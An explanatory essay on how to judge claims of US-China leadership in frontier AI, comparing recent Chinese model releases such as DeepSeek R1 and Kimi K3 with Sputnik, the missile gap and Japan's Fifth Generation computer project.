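# Who leads in frontier AI, and how to read claims of a "Sputnik moment"

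## What it means to lead in frontier AI, and what a "Sputnik moment" claims

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given date. Companies in the United States and China build nearly all of them. When a Chinese company releases a strong model, American politicians, investors and journalists often call it a "Sputnik moment", after the satellite that the Soviet Union launched in October 1957, which surprised the United States. They mean that a rival has unexpectedly caught up or gone ahead, and that the country must respond. Whether they are right depends on what "ahead" means, and people use the word in at least four different ways.

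### How companies build and run a frontier model

Most frontier models are large language models, which are programs that take in text, and often images or sound, and respond with text or computer code. A model's abilities depend on its parameters, also called weights, which are numbers that the program adjusts during training. GLM-5.4, a Chinese model from November 2026, for example, builds on an earlier model with 750 billion parameters, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026).

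Training starts with an enormous body of text. The program predicts each next fragment and adjusts its parameters slightly to make the correct prediction more likely. In post-training, developers then show the model good answers, or set it problems and reinforce whatever led to a correct solution (reinforcement learning). heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, an account of a large international review of the field, reports that recent gains have come increasingly from post-training. The company then serves the finished model by running it on banks of chips to answer users' requests, which engineers call inference.

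All of this takes compute, the processing power of specialised chips. *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research group that measures the AI industry, divides developers' compute between research, training and inference. These uses compete for the same chips, so a company that is short of them may have to choose between training its next model and serving its current one widely. Many developers do not own the chips they use. OpenAI and Anthropic get almost all their compute from cloud companies such as Microsoft, Google and Amazon, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026).

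Analysts count compute in operations, or in the equivalent number of some standard chip, usually Nvidia's H100. Lawmakers have used operations to define a frontier model. California law, according to the California Department of Technology, defines it as a general-purpose model whose training, including post-training, took more than 10²⁶ operations. A bill in Congress uses the same threshold, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). One H100 at full speed, about 10¹⁵ operations a second, would need some 3,000 years to perform that many. A fixed threshold suits a statute but is a poor guide to who is ahead, because the best models keep improving. In arguments about China, "frontier" is a relative term meaning the best there is now.

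A developer can keep a model's weights private and let customers use it only through the developer's own service, or it can publish the weights. Anyone can download an open-weight model, alter it and run it on their own machines, and the developer cannot take it back. Many Chinese companies publish their weights, while the leading American companies mostly sell access to closed models. The difference in quality between open-weight and closed models is modest. Epoch AI found that since January 2026 the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by four months on average.

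Distillation is training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. A developer sends the stronger model a very large number of questions and trains its own model to answer in the same way. The practice is not illegal and is common outside China too, according to Deccan Chronicle's *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* (2026), a Reuters report based on more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents. Those documents show Chinese developers getting better at it. American companies try to block it. Distillation complicates any claim that China has caught up, because it requires someone else's stronger model. A developer can come close to the leader this way, but it is much less clear that it could pass the leader by distillation alone.

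The main American developers in December 2026 are OpenAI (GPT), Anthropic (Claude), Google (Gemini), Meta and SpaceXAI. ABC News' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026) highlights four Chinese developers: DeepSeek, whose R1 model shook stock markets in January 2025; Moonshot AI, which released Kimi K3 in July 2026; Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, which makes the GLM models; and Alibaba, the e-commerce and cloud company that makes the Qwen models.

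### Four things called "the lead"

Lennart Heim, an AI policy researcher interviewed in *6 Graphs That Show Where the U.S. Leads China on AI* (Ostrovsky, 2026), notes that the supposed race could be towards AI in the economy, towards robots, or towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning an AI able to do most intellectual work a person can do. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) lists twelve things a country can lead in, from cyber defence to technical education, and points out that one country need not lead in all of them. Four are enough for judging claims about frontier AI.

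Most headlines are about the best released model. By Epoch AI's index, which combines many tests, every model at the frontier from 2023 until at least the start of 2026 was American, and Chinese models trailed by four to 14 months, with an average of seven. CAISI (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, put DeepSeek's V4 about eight months behind in April. But an average over many tests can hide large differences between tasks. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that Kimi K3 beat the best American models in a ranking for front-end coding, which includes building web pages. A week later, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint test by the British and American government institutes, found that K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in a simulated attack on a company network, while the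 strongest American models completed 28.5. Both results are sound, but neither settles who leads. A country could also have the best released model and still trail in use, if its companies charged so much that most of the world ran a rival's free one.

The best unreleased model is harder to identify. Companies finish models before they release them, and may hold one back for testing, safety or internal use. CAISI's comparison covers only publicly released models, as any outside comparison largely must. Heim complained to Ostrovsky that "the best metrics are the numbers we don't have." Unreleased models matter because a company can use them for its own research long before outsiders can rank them. A country could trail in every public ranking and still have the strongest model, if one of its laboratories had built it but not released it.

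A country can also lead in the resources needed to build the next model, which are chips above all, but also electricity, money and researchers. The strengths of the United States and China differ most here. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that 72% of the AI compute added since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, counting the chips China makes itself. But China has produced more energy than the United States since 2010, and Chris Miller, a historian of the chip industry, told Ostrovsky that energy is the input in which America is least competitive. A country could own most of the world's chips and still trail in released models if its developers wasted them or a rival found a method that needed far fewer chips.

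The last kind of lead is in the use of AI at home and abroad, which policy writers call diffusion. JPMorganChase describes Washington as betting on the frontier and Beijing as betting increasingly on deployment at scale. Which country leads in use depends heavily on the measure. Chinese models lead in total downloads on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models, according to Asia Times. But Chinese firms are far behind in revenue. Epoch AI estimates that China's six leading AI firms together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic earn from AI. Miller regards revenue as the best single measure of deployment. However, revenue misses much of what people do with free models. *Hedged Bets on the U.S.-China AI Race*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, adds that America is well ahead in cloud computing, which makes AI easier to roll out, and warns that the various measures rest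 on contradictory definitions of diffusion. A country could lead in use with models a year behind the best if its factories, hospitals and offices put them to work sooner.

These leads do reinforce one another. Revenue pays for chips, which companies use to train the next model. But this takes years, so a single model release is weak evidence of who holds the other three.

### What the phrase asserts

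People who call an event a "Sputnik moment" are making four claims: that it came as a surprise, that it shows that a rival is level or ahead, that the lead matters for national power, and that a national effort should follow. They seldom argue for each claim separately, although any of them can be true while the others are false.

A "Sputnik moment" implies surprise, but people who had expected a shock for years were not very surprised when one came. The phrase is older than the models it now describes. Robert Work, a former US deputy defence secretary, was already speaking of a "Sputnik moment" over AI sixty years after the satellite, as The Week's *US at risk of losing AI arms race to China and Russia* reported. A contributor to The Hill applied it to an earlier DeepSeek model in 2024. *China's AI Surge* (Manning, 2025), a paper for the American Security Project, announced "The New Sputnik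 Moment" on 14 January 2025, six days before DeepSeek released R1.

Some of them mainly wanted a national effort. CNAS (2021), another Washington think tank, recalled that Sputnik had led to new government institutions and more federal money for research and science teaching, and noted that officials and lawmakers had been calling for a new Sputnik moment. Such a call makes sense if the speaker wants more funding, but it is odd if a Sputnik moment means discovering that one's country has fallen behind.

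Measurements can show whether a rival is level or ahead, but the answer may not last. CSIS's *DeepSeek's Latest Breakthrough Is Redefining AI Race* argued that R1 was not a true Sputnik moment, partly because AI companies overtake one another with every round of releases, whereas the first satellite could be launched only once. Its other reason, that Chinese models still depended on American-made hardware, concerns resources.

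The claim about national power matters most but gets the least argument. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has written that a Chinese lead in AI would gravely endanger the world, because projects linked to the Communist Party could come to dominate democracies militarily, for example with AI-driven drones. Bauschard agrees that the United States cannot simply stop, but says the argument leaves out steps between having a better model and winning a war. Somebody has to source the minerals, build the drones and train the units. The advantage also has to work outside a test, survive the other side's countermeasures and last beyond the next release. These conditions are reasonable, and a country's place in an AI ranking does not by itself show that it can meet them. Amodei could still be right, since a large enough lead in, say, cyber attack might meet them all.

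Chinese state media analyse the phrase in much the same way in order to reject it. People's Daily Online's *Beyond Sputnik* (2026) treats it as standing for a shock that signals a shift in power and justifies confrontation between blocs, and presents DeepSeek's work instead as a gift to humanity. The article also criticises American chip restrictions, so its account of Chinese motives is not impartial.

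### What would count as a real one

Huw Roberts tried to define what would count as a Sputnik moment in *What Would a 'Sputnik Moment' for US–China AI Competition Look Like?*, an early 2025 essay for the British defence think tank RUSI. He did not think DeepSeek qualified. The company had trained its models on Nvidia chips bought before American export controls covered them, so its success did not show that the controls had failed. Western companies already knew many of its techniques. Since DeepSeek had published its work, competitors with far more compute could build on it.

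Roberts defines a genuine Sputnik moment as American capabilities being surpassed, and sees two likely ways this could happen. China might use cheap, good models throughout its economy until a productivity gap opened up. Or Chinese scientists might make rapid progress with another kind of AI, such as systems modelled on the brain, while American companies spent everything on scaling up the current kind. Roberts thinks China is unlikely to pass the United States in advanced AI in the medium term as long as bigger models keep getting better.

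This test is useful because it defines in advance what would count, but it has two gaps. First, by Roberts's own account, Washington would only slowly notice a rival overtaking it through the productivity route, so that would be serious but would lack the surprise of Sputnik. Second, the releases that caused alarm in 2026 took neither route. DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 are large language models, like those American companies build, and they alarmed people because they came so close to the American models. The RUSI criteria offer little help in assessing a rival that nearly catches up using the same technology and stays close.

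### Six questions for each case

The same six questions help with any event that people call a Sputnik moment, in either country.

1. What was shown? A working model that outsiders can test is better evidence than a company's own scores, a plan or a budget.

2. Compared with what? The choice of opponent, test and unit can each change the verdict. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the gap at about 3%, which sounds like nothing, but a few points near the top of a test may take many months to gain.

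3. Was it predictable? Before Kimi K3, American officials and executives took comfort in estimates that China was six to 12 months behind, according to Axios. A Chinese model that matches an American one eight months later is what those estimates predict. One that does so after two months is news.

4. Who made the claim, and what did they stand to gain? In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg, in front of the Senate after the Cambridge Analytica data scandal, warned that restricting American innovation in areas such as facial recognition would mean falling behind China. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* treats this as an early case of a company using China to head off regulation. An interest does not make a claim false, but it is a reason to look for evidence from someone without one.

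5. What was done in response? New laws, money and institutions count, provided they were not already on the way. A programme that officials had drafted before the event owes it at most some publicity.

6. Where did the gap stand some months later? In July 2026 the testing company Artificial Analysis ranked Kimi K3 third in the world. By mid-September, ABC News reported, it was ninth, behind newer models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and SpaceXAI.

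## Sputnik, the missile gap and Japan's Fifth Generation computers

The original Sputnik moment is easier to check than any of its successors, because the American government has since declassified many of its files. The Soviet Union launched Sputnik 1 on 4 October 1957. It was an aluminium sphere 22 inches (56 centimetres) across that weighed 183 pounds (83 kilograms), with four long aerials and a radio beacon that beeped. It circled the Earth every 96 minutes until it fell from orbit three months later. The historian Launius, in *Sputnik and the Origins of the Space Age*, calls the satellite "decidedly unspectacular". The project was not a secret, since both superpowers had announced in 1955 that they would launch satellites during the International Geophysical Year, a joint research programme that ran from July 1957 to the end of 1958.

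### What the launch proved

The rocket was more important than the satellite. Soviet engineers had built the rocket, the R-7, as an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), which can carry a nuclear warhead from one continent to another. The Soviet news agency had announced a successful test flight in August, and the satellite launch on 4 October made that claim much harder to doubt. The first satellite planned for Vanguard, the American programme, weighed only about three and a half pounds. Donald Quarles, the deputy defence secretary, conceded that Soviet long-range rocketry was more advanced than American officials had believed, according to the minutes of the National Security Council (1957) for 10 October.

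Sputnik showed that the Russians could reach orbit, but not that they had a usable weapon. That would also require a warhead that could survive re-entry and land near its target, and enough missiles ready to fire. Eisenhower (1957), in *The President's News Conference*, accepted that the Russians had a very powerful rocket, but pointed out that anyone who didn't know its accuracy knew "nothing at all" about its usefulness in war. By contrast, Senator Richard Russell, who chaired the Armed Services Committee, said that the Russians had "the ultimate weapon" beyond a doubt.

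Russell was wrong. The R-7 burned super-cold propellant that crews could not keep in the missile for long, and it needed enormous launch facilities. The Soviet Union deployed only four as ICBMs, according to a NASA history. The rocket did far better as a space launcher, flying well over a thousand times.

### What Eisenhower knew, and what he did not

Sputnik's launch surprised the public but not the government. *Sputnik and US Intelligence* (Ryan and Keeley, 2017) reviews the warnings that reached the White House. In December 1955, intelligence analysts predicted that the Soviets could orbit a simple satellite by 1958. In March 1957, they moved the date up to the end of that year. Allen Dulles, the head of the CIA, told the National Security Council that the launch had not come as a surprise.

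Eisenhower also had photographs from the U-2, a high-altitude spy plane that the CIA had begun flying over the Soviet Union in 1956. Americans were then worried about a "bomber gap", partly because a 1955 Soviet air show had made the Soviet bomber fleet look much larger than it was. The photographs showed that no such fleet existed, but Eisenhower could not say so publicly without admitting to the flights. According to the Cold War Museum, many members of Congress did not know about the flights either, and could not understand why officials kept lowering their estimates of Soviet strength.

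Eisenhower did not know from the U-2 that the Soviets had hardly any missiles, because the planes had covered only part of a very large country. He was also reluctant to send more. In April 1959 he approved several flights and withdrew his approval the next day, according to the CIA's history of the U-2 (1992). He judged that the Soviets could not build enough ICBMs for a first strike in the near future. He turned out to be right, but he could not have proved it. His own advisers thought the United States was behind on some points. George Kistiakowsky, a chemist who advised him on missiles, put the Soviets about a year ahead on the ICBM, according to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conference with the President*.

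Historians disagree about how frightened ordinary Americans were. Launius thinks "hysteria" is the only word for the mood. Samuel Lubell, a political analyst who studied public opinion at the time, found no evidence of panic. Politicians and editors were certainly alarmed, and some had something to gain. Lyndon Johnson, the Democratic leader in the Senate, began planning an investigation on the night of the launch. Launius thinks Johnson was genuinely concerned but also saw a chance to attack the Republicans over Sputnik as they had attacked the Democrats over the "loss" of China.

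### Could the United States have launched first?

The United States could almost certainly have launched a satellite before the Soviet Union did. On 20 September 1956, more than a year before Sputnik, the US Army fired a Jupiter-C rocket that lifted a dummy fourth stage to a height of 682 miles. A live fourth stage could have put a satellite into orbit, according to Popular Science's *The Interservice Rivalry that Delayed America's First Satellite Launch*.

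The Army had asked for the satellite job in 1955 and promised to be ready a year before Vanguard, a Navy project whose rocket was still partly being designed. As Ryan and Keeley explain, the administration chose Vanguard because it was expected to carry better scientific instruments, looked more peaceful and would not slow down work on missiles. Eisenhower hoped to send up spy satellites later, so he also wanted a scientific satellite to establish "freedom of space", the principle that a satellite may pass over any country. Sputnik established it for him by flying over nearly every country without protest from any government. Quarles told Eisenhower that the Russians had unintentionally "done us a good turn".

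Some officials had warned that coming second would harm the United States. Nelson Rockefeller, then an aide to Eisenhower, wrote in May 1955 that the prestige at stake made this "a race that we cannot afford to lose". Eisenhower did not think it was a race. After Sputnik, John Hagen, who ran Vanguard, testified that he could have beaten the Soviets if the government had given his project higher priority.

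The Soviet programme was trying to launch the first satellite and the American one was not, so Sputnik was good evidence of the two governments' priorities but weaker evidence of what their engineers could do. Eisenhower's mistake was to underestimate how much the launch would affect national prestige, despite repeated warnings.

### The response

Eisenhower at first wanted to change very little. On 8 October he quietly asked for the Army to get a rocket ready, but two days later he told his advisers that the country had a good plan and would stick to it. On 3 November the Soviets launched Sputnik 2, which weighed 1,120 pounds and carried a dog. On 6 December a Vanguard rocket rose about three feet in front of invited reporters and exploded. The Army received its orders on 8 November and put Explorer 1 into orbit on 31 January 1958.

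The United States had trailed by just under four months if we measure the gap in time, as people now do for AI models. Measured by weight, the Soviet lead was larger and lasted longer, since Sputnik 3, launched in May 1958, weighed nearly 3,000 pounds. But the small American satellites had better instruments. Scientists used them to discover the radiation belts around the Earth, which the heavy Sputniks had missed.

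New institutions followed within a year:

- On 7 February 1958 the Defense Department gained the Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA, later DARPA), which funds speculative military research.
- On 29 July Eisenhower signed the law that created NASA. It opened on 1 October with 8,240 staff and about $340 million, according to NASA. Some 8,000 of the staff came from an aviation research agency founded in 1915, so at first NASA was largely an old body with a new name and a wider job.
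- On 2 September Eisenhower signed the National Defense Education Act, which provided about $1 billion over four years for student loans and for teaching science, mathematics and languages. The National Archives' teaching site, DocsTeach's *Memorandum of Conference with President Eisenhower on October 8, 1957* (1957), links both this act and the NASA law to Sputnik.
- Congress gave the National Science Foundation, which pays for university research, $134 million for 1959, nearly $100 million more than the year before.

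Eisenhower still disliked spending for prestige. When Republican leaders discussed a Moon shot in February 1958, he said he would rather have a good missile, because "we didn't have any enemies on the moon". After a Soviet cosmonaut orbited the Earth in April 1961, Eisenhower's successor, John F. Kennedy, decided to send people to the Moon.

### The missile gap

Sputnik had shown that the Soviets could build a large rocket, and Americans were soon arguing about how many they would build. The "missile gap" was the belief that the Soviet Union was acquiring ICBMs faster than the United States and might soon have enough to destroy American bombers on the ground.

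Parkinson and Potter (2011), in *Closing the Missile Gap*, a formerly secret history by two CIA analysts, set the official forecasts beside the numbers that later analysis established. These are the forecasts of early 1960, in launchers ready to fire:

| Date | Actual number | Air Force's forecast | Forecast of the intelligence agencies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-1960 | 4 | 35 | 35 |
| Mid-1961 | 4 | 185 | 140–200 |
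| Mid-1962 | 38 | 385 | 250–350 |
| Mid-1963 | 91 | 640 | 350–450 |

US intelligence agencies' estimates of Soviet ICBMs for mid-1961 were too high by a factor of 35 to 50. Soviet engineers kept testing the R-7 missile, so analysts assumed that the army would deploy it widely, and worked out how many one or two factories could make. They did not know that Soviet leaders had decided to build only a few and wait for a better model. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, encouraged the mistake by announcing in February 1959 that his country was mass-producing ICBMs. A CIA paper that June accepted this as fact.

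Some evidence pointed against a missile gap. A panel of outside experts had expected the Soviets to carry out 30 to 40 test flights by the summer of 1959, but they managed only 25, which did not look like a crash programme. CIA analysts also calculated from American experience that a force of 500 missiles would need up to half a million construction workers, and found no trace of them. In the spring of 1960 a working group reviewed about 95 suspected launch sites and could confirm only the test range. But the U-2 had not photographed large parts of the country, so nobody could rule out missiles there, and the Air Force concluded that the search was missing them. On 1 May 1960 the Soviets shot down a U-2 on its way to photograph some of the most suspicious sites, and the flights stopped.

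In August the agencies tried again and could not agree. The Army and Navy predicted that the Soviets would have about 200 ICBMs by mid-1963, the head of the CIA predicted 400, and the Air Force 700. The document had 36 dissenting footnotes, which Parkinson and Potter think served the short-term interests of the individual services. That is hard to prove, but the Air Force had the most to gain from a high number because it operated the American bombers and ICBMs.

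Kennedy, then a Democratic senator, began using the phrase "missile gap" in 1958 and campaigned on it for the presidency in 1960. Historians still argue about how much he knew, since officials briefed him during the campaign. I don't think the record shows that he simply lied.

The government's experts were forecasting hundreds of Soviet missiles, and the first satellite to photograph an ICBM site did not fly until December 1960, a month after the election. But the same experts believed the Soviets had only about ten missiles in place at the time. Kennedy did not convey this in his speeches.

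The satellite belonged to a secret programme called Corona. Its first successful camera mission, in August 1960, returned 20 pounds of film from orbit. By the summer of 1961 its pictures had identified ICBM sites under construction and ruled out many suspected ones. Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet colonel spying for the CIA and the British, reported that Khrushchev was bluffing about having a large missile force. The State Department's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (21 September 1961) cut the agencies' estimate to between 10 and 25 launchers. The Air Force disagreed and estimated about 50. The true number was lower than either estimate, but the agencies' new forecast of 75 to 125 launchers for mid-1963 proved accurate, as the Soviets then had 91.

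Bird and Bird point out in *Penetrating the Iron Curtain* that there had been a missile gap all along, in the United States' favour. The Soviet threat was real elsewhere, however. The same estimate credited the Soviets with 250 to 300 medium-range missile launchers, most of them within reach of America's allies in Europe.

### What the fear paid for

The US government spent some of the money on weapons to close a missile gap that did not exist. According to Bird and Bird, it started or accelerated about a dozen strategic attack programmes at once after Sputnik, and had no firm basis for choosing between them until the estimates improved. The United States went on to build 1,000 Minuteman ICBMs.

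Other spending was worthwhile. On 7 February 1958, the day ARPA was created, two scientific advisers brought Eisenhower a proposal for a satellite that would take photographs and drop the film back to Earth in a capsule, according to the Eisenhower Library's *Memorandum of Conference with the President* (1958). The government approved the satellite programme, Corona, during the months of alarm, and it later did much to show that the alarm was unfounded. In 1961 ARPA took on a computing project with an initial budget of $5.8 million, partly to find a use for a large computer that the Air Force no longer needed. The office that grew out of this project later paid for the network from which the internet developed, and for much of the early research in AI.

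These benefits do not mean that the fear was justified, or that a country should create fear whenever it wants better science. Engineers had been proposing spy satellites since the 1940s, and Congress could have funded universities without Sputnik, though it had not done so on anything like this scale. The best investments, in research, education and better information about the rival, were fairly general and would have been useful whether or not the Soviets were ahead.

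### Japan's Fifth Generation project

In 1982, twenty-five years after Sputnik, Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry set off a similar alarm when it began a ten-year research project to build "fifth generation" computers. Engineers defined the earlier generations by their components, from vacuum tubes and transistors to increasingly dense chips. The planners wanted the fifth to reason, store large amounts of expert knowledge, and understand speech and ordinary language.

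The Fifth Generation project used logic programming, in which a programmer gives the machine facts and rules and the machine derives what follows. Given the facts that Anna is Ben's mother and Ben is Carl's father, and a rule defining a grandmother, it can derive that Anna is Carl's grandmother. Each such step is called a logical inference. The project aimed for 100 million to a billion inferences a second, when computers of the time managed perhaps 100,000 at best. Its engineers planned to reach that speed by having many processors work on a problem at once.

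The Japanese government spent a little over 50 billion yen on the project, or about $400 million at 1992 exchange rates, although some accounts give figures in the billions of dollars. That was a lot for computer research, but the fear the project caused was out of proportion to its budget. Japanese companies had recently overtaken American ones in cars, consumer electronics and memory chips, so people were ready to believe that computers would be next.

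The best-known warning was *The Fifth Generation*, a 1983 book by the Stanford computer scientist Edward Feigenbaum and the writer Pamela McCorduck. They argued that Japan could dominate the computer industry and called for an American national effort. Feigenbaum was a leading expert who had pioneered expert systems, programs that apply specialists' rules to problems such as medical diagnosis. He had also helped found companies that sold these systems, so he stood to benefit if the government took his advice.

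Unlike Sputnik, which anyone with a suitable radio could hear in 1957, Japan's Fifth Generation project was still only a list of goals in 1982, and nobody knew whether any country could reach them. American observers were comparing what Japan hoped to have in ten years with what their own companies already had. Forecasts of a missile gap had rested on a similar comparison, but they at least started from a rocket that worked.

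Governments and companies responded all the same:

- DARPA began the Strategic Computing Initiative in 1983 and spent $1 billion on it over ten years, more than twice what Japan spent. It aimed at machine intelligence for military use, including a vehicle that could drive itself and an assistant for fighter pilots.
- American computer and chip companies, normally competitors, set up a joint research company, the Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation (MCC).
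- Britain, which Japan had invited to take part in its project, launched the Alvey Programme instead. It ran from 1984 to 1990 and supported research in computing and expert systems.
- Sweden founded an institute of computer science in 1985.

By 1992 the Japanese researchers had built working parallel machines with hundreds of processors, along with an operating system and programming languages for them. This work advanced the study of how to run logic programs on many processors at once. But the machines could not hold a conversation or reason like an expert, and hardly anyone wanted to buy them. Ordinary computers had become faster and cheaper every year, which left little reason to pay for special hardware. A bigger obstacle than inference speed was that people still had to write down the knowledge for the machine to reason with, and much of what people know is very hard to put into rules.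 The ministry ended up offering the software free to anyone, including foreigners.

The American effort also missed its largest goals. DARPA's self-driving vehicle could follow a road only slowly and in good conditions, and the effort did not produce general machine intelligence. MCC never gave its members a decisive advantage over Japan, and it stopped work in 2000. As after Sputnik, some of the money still produced useful results. DARPA's funding helped develop parallel computers and early research on autonomous driving, and its work on military planning led to software that the armed forces used to move troops and supplies in the Gulf War of 1991.

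## DeepSeek R1, January 2025

On 20 January 2025 DeepSeek, a Hangzhou company backed by the hedge fund High-Flyer, released R1, a reasoning model that writes out its working, often at length, before it gives an answer. DeepSeek published the weights and a paper on how it had trained them. Anyone with enough chips could therefore run R1 on the day it came out, whereas American analysts spent years guessing about the R-7 missile. DeepSeek also offered the model in a free chatbot app.

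### How DeepSeek built it

DeepSeek made R1 by further training V3, a model it had released a month earlier. The company's *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) states that V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them to process each token, or fragment of text. Engineers call this design a mixture of experts. *Assembly of Experts* (2025) explains that most layers of V3 contain 256 small networks, the "experts", and a router that picks eight of them for each token. An additional shared expert processes every token. All 671 billion parameters still have to fit in memory, but each token needs only about as much computation as it would in an ordinary model with 37 billion parameters.

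If the router keeps picking the same few experts, the chips that hold the others sit idle. To prevent this, DeepSeek slightly lowered an expert's score after any training step in which it had too much work, and raised the score when it had too little. DeepSeek also did much of the arithmetic with 8-bit numbers instead of the usual 16-bit ones, and arranged the training so that chips kept computing while data travelled between them. The overlap mattered because DeepSeek was using Nvidia's H800, a version of the H100 with slower links between chips, which Nvidia made for China to comply with American export rules.

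V3 was already one of the best at mathematics among models that answer without long working, but it still failed most of the hard competition problems that DeepSeek tested it on. To improve its reasoning, DeepSeek used reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check. Its paper *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes the procedure:

1. The model writes 16 answers to the same question.
2. A program marks them. In mathematics it compares the final answer with the known one, and in programming it runs the code against a set of tests.
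3. The program works out how much better or worse each answer did than the others in its group: it subtracts the group's average reward and divides by the standard deviation.
4. Training adjusts the parameters to make the better answers more likely and the worse ones less likely, with a limit on how far any one step can move the model.

If four of the 16 answers are right, and a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each right answer then scores +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If all 16 are right, or all are wrong, they all equal the average and the model learns nothing from that question. An older method needed a second model, usually about as large as the first, to estimate how well an answer was going. Comparing the answers with one another made the second model unnecessary.

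DeepSeek first tried this on V3's base model without showing it any worked solutions, and called the result R1-Zero. On the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition for American high-school students, its accuracy rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. Its answers also became much longer, and words such as "wait" and "mistake" became five to seven times as common as the model rechecked earlier steps more often. Nobody had programmed it to do this, but longer answers with more checking were more often right, so the training reinforced them.

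R1-Zero mixed Chinese with English and was weak at tasks such as writing. For R1, DeepSeek started again from the base model, trained it on a few thousand examples of readable reasoning, and repeated the reinforcement learning. The next stage of training used about 800,000 more examples. Three-quarters of these were reasoning examples that an earlier version had produced and DeepSeek had filtered for correctness. A last round of reinforcement learning made the model more helpful and less likely to produce harmful answers.

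### R1 beside OpenAI's o1

The obvious model to compare R1 with was o1, OpenAI's reasoning model. DeepSeek published these scores, which are percentages except for the Codeforces rating:

| Test | R1 | o1 |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 79.8 | 79.2 |
| MATH-500 (mathematics problems) | 97.3 | 96.4 |
| Codeforces (programming contests) | 2,029 | 2,061 |
| SWE-bench Verified (repairing real software) | 49.2 | 48.9 |
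| Aider Polyglot (editing code) | 53.3 | 61.7 |
| GPQA Diamond (doctoral-level science) | 71.5 | 75.7 |
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 30.1 | 47.0 |

R1 and o1 were about equal in mathematics and contest programming. R1 scored slightly higher on the 2024 AIME, but the exam had only 30 problems, so the lead amounts to less than a fifth of one problem. R1 scored lower than o1 on science questions and code editing, and much lower on simple factual questions. A headline saying that R1 had matched o1 was right about mathematics and contest programming, the skills DeepSeek had trained hardest.

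DeepSeek tested R1 itself but copied o1's scores from OpenAI's reports because o1 was hard to access from mainland China, so the test conditions may have differed. The company removed about six million texts from its mathematical training data because they overlapped with test questions, but it concedes that its filter could not catch paraphrases. Some outside evidence was consistent with DeepSeek's scores. On Chatbot Arena, users compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one. In the site's ranking on 24 January, adjusted for the style of the answers, R1 shared first place with o1 and a Google model.

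OpenAI had reached roughly this level at least four months before DeepSeek published R1. It released a preview of o1 in September 2024 and published scores for the full model at the same time. The gap looks smaller in DeepSeek's paper because the OpenAI model is labelled "o1-1217", after the version of 17 December, which came out less than five weeks before R1. In December OpenAI had also announced a stronger successor, o3, which it had not yet released when R1 came out. R1 was therefore close to the best model that the public could use, but further behind the best unreleased one.

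A four-month gap is at the short end of the range that Epoch AI later measured for Chinese models, so R1 was early, but not exceptionally so. The V3 report, published in December, had already explained that DeepSeek trained V3 partly on the outputs of a model from its "R1 series", so specialists who read it knew that DeepSeek had a reasoning model good enough to help train another.

American rivals also suspected DeepSeek of distillation, or training its models on the output of OpenAI's. DeepSeek's paper acknowledges that the web pages in V3's training data contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, and that V3 may have learned from them indirectly, but denies that the company included them on purpose. Outsiders cannot check this from the weights. The reinforcement learning is easier to credit to DeepSeek, because the company had published the method, and training a model with a program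 that marks its answers doesn't require a stronger model to copy.

### The $5.6 million

Many people found R1's price more alarming than its scores. The figure they repeated, $5.576 million, comes from the V3 report. It is the number of GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one chip running for one hour) used to train V3, multiplied by an assumed rental price of $2 an hour. DeepSeek trained V3 on a cluster of 2,048 H800s and counted 2.788 million GPU-hours: 2.664 million for the main training, 119,000 for teaching the model to handle longer texts and 5,000 for post-training.

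The figure is plausible, although some Americans thought it was a lie. Neal Khosla, an entrepreneur, posted on 24 January that DeepSeek was faking its low cost as a form of economic warfare. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per active parameter per token. V3 had 37 billion active parameters and 14.8 trillion tokens of training text, which gives about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. To finish in 2.664 million GPU-hours, each chip had to run at about a third of an H100's full speed, which is normal for a large training run. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) made a more careful estimate from the known relationship between a model's size, its data and the computation needed to train it. It predicted 2.5 million GPU-hours, close to the reported figure, and concluded that V3's design still followed the earlier scaling laws. The rule-of-thumb calculation relies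 on DeepSeek's own figure for the amount of training text, but the paper derived a similar amount, about 13.4 trillion tokens, from the size of the model.

The trouble came when people compared this sum with everything an American company spends. It leaves out most of what DeepSeek needed to be able to train V3 at all:

- **Earlier research and experiments.** The V3 report states this exclusion in plain terms. A company tries many designs on smaller models before it risks two months on a big one.
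- **Staff.** More than 200 researchers signed DeepSeek's five main papers, according to the Hoover Institution, which studied where they had trained and worked.
- **Buying the chips.** A rental price covers only a small share of a chip's purchase price. If an H800 cost $30,000, a plausible price at the time, the 2,048 in the cluster would have cost about $61 million, before buildings and networking.
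- **R1.** DeepSeek gave no figure for the reinforcement learning until September 2025, when a revised version of its paper put R1's own training at 147,000 GPU-hours, or $294,000. That includes R1-Zero and the creation of training examples, but not the preparatory experiments on a smaller model.

The training costs of V3 and R1 add up to about $5.9 million. Newspapers that reported R1's cost as "under $6 million" therefore confused the two models, but their figure was roughly right. Their more serious mistake was to treat the cost of a final training run as the cost of catching up.

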